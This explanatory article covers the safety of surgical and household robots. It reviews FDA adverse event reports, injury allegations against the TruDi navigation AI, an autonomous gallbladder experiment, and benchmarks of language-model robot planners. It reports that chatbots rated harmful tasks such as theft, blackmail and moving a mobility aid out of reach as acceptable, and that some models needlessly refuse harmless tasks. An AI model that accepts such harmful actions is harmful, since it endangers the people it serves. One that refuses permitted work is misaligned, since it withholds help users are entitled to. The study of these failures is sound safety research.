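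### Who chooses the movement

The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, is a remote-controlled tool. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified 3D picture and moves a pair of controls, and the robot repeats those movements on a smaller scale with instruments inside the patient. The robot filters out hand tremor, but the surgeon decides where to cut.

A learned surgical robot uses camera images to generate its own movements rather than copying a surgeon's hands, though a surgeon may be watching. Navigation systems don't move anything, but they show the surgeon where the instruments are, so an error can lead even a skilled surgeon to the wrong place.

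### Fourteen years of adverse event reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of suspected problems with medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) searched it for reports about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

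In 1,557 cases, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and the team usually had to stop and look for them. Another 1,111 reports described sparking instruments or damaged tip covers, with 193 injuries, mostly ones that stray current would be expected to cause, such as burns. In 1,078 cases, an instrument moved without a command, wouldn't stop or didn't respond. Those reports included 52 injuries and two deaths.

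The researchers also read the death and injury reports made up to 2012. Of 86 deaths, the reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's health and 6 to mistakes by staff. The other 27 reports gave too little information. By contrast, 254 of the 410 injury reports involved a device malfunction. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 per cent of all the reports, and surgeons' mistakes are less likely to appear in a database about devices, so these figures don't show that machines injure more patients than surgeons do.

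Many events had several causes. In one operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error it couldn't recover from. The surgeon continued by controlling the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation ran long, and the patient was injured. The team also seems to have had too little training for that kind of fault.

It is tempting to divide the reports by the number of operations and call the result a rate, but

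$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share of events reported}$$

and nobody knows the last term. The database has 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, while hospitals that published their own records averaged 3. If those hospitals were typical, only about 15 per cent of malfunctions reached the FDA. The share can also change. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer had changed how it reported broken cables and the press had begun to question the robot's safety. The operations themselves may have been no more dangerous than before.

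Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) mislabel 0.0834 per cent, the rate of reported injuries and deaths alone, as the "overall" adverse event rate.

Comparisons between kinds of surgery are somewhat more reliable, if each kind is missing a similar share of reports. Between 2007 and 2013, robotic operations on the chest, head and neck had 52 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The chest, head and neck operations are harder, and surgeons had less practice doing them with a robot.

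### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a short path between two points the surgeon picks.

A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted unconfirmed reports to the FDA about TruDi, a surgical navigation system. Before AI was added to the system, there were reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, there were reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and of at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.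 One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another reported case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull.

That is roughly 3 reports a year before and 25 a year after. But if surgeons used TruDi three times as often and reported three times as large a share of problems, the count would rise about that much without any change in safety. Reuters does not give the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

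Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022, leading to an injured carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. Donna Fernihough's artery allegedly burst during an operation on 19 May 2023. The AI Incident Database also records her case, as *Incident 1528*. She claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both suits were still open in February 2026.

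Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

Integra is right that the reports can't establish a cause, but they don't rule out the software either. Any navigation system has to track the surgeon's instruments, with or without AI, so the alleged position errors could have come from the new software, the older tracking equipment, the set-up in the operating room or the surgeon. Comparing the positions TruDi displayed with scans of the injuries would provide much stronger evidence than the number of reports.

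American rules make such questions hard to answer before a device is sold. Most medical devices with AI reach the market without tests on patients, because the maker can cite an older authorised device, even one without AI. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of authorisation, about twice the usual figure.

### Gallbladders without a surgeon's hands

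In 2025 Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published an experiment with SRT-H, a learned system that controlled a da Vinci research robot. The robot performed one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping shut and cutting the duct and artery that connect the organ to the body.

The robot learned by imitation. The researchers recorded people performing the steps on pig tissue and labelled the recordings with short descriptions. One model learned to use the camera image to choose an instruction in words, such as an order to place the next clip. A second model turned the instruction into movements. When the second model made a mistake, the first could issue a correction, such as moving an arm to the right before trying again.

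The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on each without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon would.

Self-correction matters a lot in a long procedure. If e is the chance of a slip at each step and c is the chance of recovering from it, the robot completes 17 steps with probability

$$P = \big(1-e(1-c)\big)^{17}$$

If a robot slipped at one step in five and could not recover, it would finish only 2 per cent of operations. If it recovered from 95 per cent of its slips, it would finish 84 per cent. But this calculation assumes that a slip can be undone. A robot that misses a piece of tissue can grasp again, but cutting the wrong duct causes immediate harm. Keenan and colleagues note lawsuits over bile duct injuries in robotic gallbladder surgery, in which a surgeon was choosing where to cut.

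Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive, but the sample is small. A robot that failed 30 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding in all eight. The organs were also outside the body. A living patient breathes and bleeds, and blood can hide the duct within seconds. Inflammation or scar tissue can make the anatomy look unlike anything in the training data. If the robot could not handle these conditions, it would have to detect this early enough for a person to take over.

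Some later work gives the robot a smaller job. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated robots that assist with the thread while a human surgeon sews, and concluded that this is feasible. Other researchers are trying to work around the shortage of recorded operations. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available surgical videos, and *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to learn from less data. More data should help with unusual anatomy, but videos of operations that went well contain few examples of handling an emergency.

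### Language models as robot planners

Household robots have to cope with requests that nobody programmed. Several research systems therefore use a language model as a planner. In one well-known method, SayCan, the robot has a list of possible actions and scores each one:

$$\text{score}(a) = P(\text{robot can do } a) \times P(a \text{ fits the instruction})$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. The formula has no term for harm, so safety depends on the language model giving harmful actions a low probability, or on another part of the system blocking them.

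Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested both discrimination and safety in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; final version in a robotics journal, 2025). For discrimination, they used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to compare ways a robot could act toward different people. Mistral favored disgust as the robot's facial expression toward people described as Christian, Muslim, Jewish or Iraqi. GPT-3.5 favored asking a non-disabled person to carry a heavy box, which might be reasonable in some cases, but it also tended to favor a non-disabled person over a deaf person for cooking dinner. The models had to choose from a fixed list and couldn't object that a person's religion was irrelevant.

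In the safety test, four chatbots rated 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away someone's mobility aid. Four of the tasks, such as picking out criminals by their appearance, were also impossible to do properly. The counts for impossible tasks combine two versions of the prompt.

| Failures | CoPilot | Gemini | ChatGPT | HuggingChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
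| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 4 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks rated feasible | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

All four models accepted the instruction to move a user's mobility aid out of reach. The researchers count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, comparing it to an aircraft part that breaks in an early test.

The first row is the most worrying. The second is weaker evidence, because a model can correctly judge that a robot could steal a credit card and still refuse to carry out the theft. Context also changes what counts as harmful. Handing someone a photo and asking for $200 could be blackmail in an office but an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

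No robot moved in any of these tests. The chatbots date from December 2023, and each answered every version of the prompt once. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) called such robots "currently unsafe" when it announced the results, although the models were by then almost two years old. The newer models in the lending tests mostly treated names alike, so the discrimination results may well have changed too. The case for testing before use holds regardless of the old scores, because a robot maker can't assume that a model trained to chat will be safe when it controls an arm.

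### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

A robot can also hurt someone while following a harmless instruction. *Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026) introduced a test with 91 hazardous household scenes, based on product safety standards and home-insurance surveys. The hazards include appliances left in a dangerous state, badly placed objects and children nearby. Some of the tested models choose actions from pictures and text, while others produce robot movements directly. The model receives the result of each action before choosing the next, and the simulator checks whether the scene has reached a predefined dangerous state.

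In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised a household risk but did not act safely when controlling a robot. Testing only whether it could describe the danger would have missed this failure.

The benchmark adds 12 similar scenes with no hazard, because otherwise a robot that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. With only 12 scenes, a model that needlessly refused one harmless task in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of refusing none of them.

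*SafeCasa* (2026) tested a robot model, GR00T N1.5, on six simple pick-and-place tasks, running each 100 times. People watched the videos for unsafe events and recorded safety separately from success, since a robot can put a cup in the right place and still knock a plate on the way. Some episodes were difficult to judge because they didn't fit a single label, such as when the robot dropped an object and then hit a plate while trying to pick it up again. Each annotator labelled different tasks, so the study couldn't measure whether annotators agreed.

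Systems did poorly in older tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 set of 750 simulated household tasks, they refused only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions. The highest risk rate on detailed hazardous tasks was 69 per cent. In IS-Bench, which has 161 scenarios, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but left more tasks unfinished. Household robots therefore involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that lenders face, and too many false alarms might lead a family to switch the safety check off.

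Another approach is to have a second model monitor the robot. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can spot unsafe actions on video and proposes a detector that balances speed against accuracy. Speed matters because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres while a detector spends one second processing the video.

### Someone to stop the machine

| | Surgeon-controlled robot | Learned surgical robot | Household robot |
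|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses each movement | The surgeon | The model | The model |
| Who can stop it | The surgeon and the team | The surgeon and the team, if they notice in time | The user, if present and able |
| After a stop | The team finishes another way | The team takes over in the middle of a step | The user has to deal with whatever the robot left |

Operating teams prepare for failure. In the FDA reports, teams found 1,019 malfunctions before the operation had begun, and in 780 cases they switched to a technique without the robot. A household has no such team, and the user may be asleep, at work or a young child, or may have bought the robot because they cannot get out of a chair.

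The surgeon's advantage could shrink as robots improve. A surgeon who only watches may lose concentration, as Uber's test driver did, and get out of practice. Keenan and colleagues cite estimates that a surgeon needs 150 to 250 robotic prostate removals to become proficient. If robots did the routine cases, new surgeons would have fewer to learn on, yet they would have to take over at the hardest moments of difficult cases.

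Responsibility is slightly clearer in hospitals. A patient can sue the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer. The cases Keenan and colleagues list include a $700,000 settlement after a robot arm moved by itself during a gallbladder operation and cut the patient's liver. But defendants won about 78 per cent of the US verdicts on robotic surgery between 2014 and 2021. Someone hurt by a household robot might have to work out whether the robot's maker, the language model's developer or the person who gave the instruction was at fault.

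### Force limits and emergency stops

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, allows people and robots to share a workspace if any contact stays below limits taken from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons when the robot presses steadily, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and twice that for a brief bump.

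Engineers turn the force limit F into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring with stiffness k. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, the robot's speed must satisfy

$$v \le \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

where m_R and m_H are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms could then travel at up to about 0.63 metres per second. If it picked up a 10-kilogram load, it would have to slow down to about 0.48.

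Limiting contact force works well for a blunt arm that bumps into an adult, but it does little to address the danger of what the arm is holding. Pressing a knife with 20 newtons is far below the force limit, but on an edge 10 millimetres long and 0.05 millimetres wide, the pressure is more than 30 times what the specification allows on the breastbone. Hot oil from a pan can burn someone without any contact force. The limits also come from research on adults, so they are a poor guide for toddlers. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, relies heavily on the maker to identify such hazards in its own risk assessment.

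Force limits can't protect patients in the same way during surgery, because a surgical robot has to cut, and the force that correctly cuts one duct will also cut the one next to it. Surgical robots have a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77.

An emergency stop halts a machine that is moving wrongly, provided that someone sees the problem and can reach the button. Stopping can create new problems, as it did for Cruise's taxis in traffic. A two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power, and a robot helping someone out of bed may drop them. Surgical robots also stop themselves when they detect certain faults. After the 536 system errors in the FDA reports, surgical teams finished the operation without the robot in 330 cases and rescheduled it in 133.

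Neither safeguard would help much with the instruction that all four chatbots accepted. A robot could slowly push an empty wheelchair into a corner, without touching anyone, and then stop. The wheelchair's owner would be left in bed or on the sofa, perhaps unable to reach the stop button.
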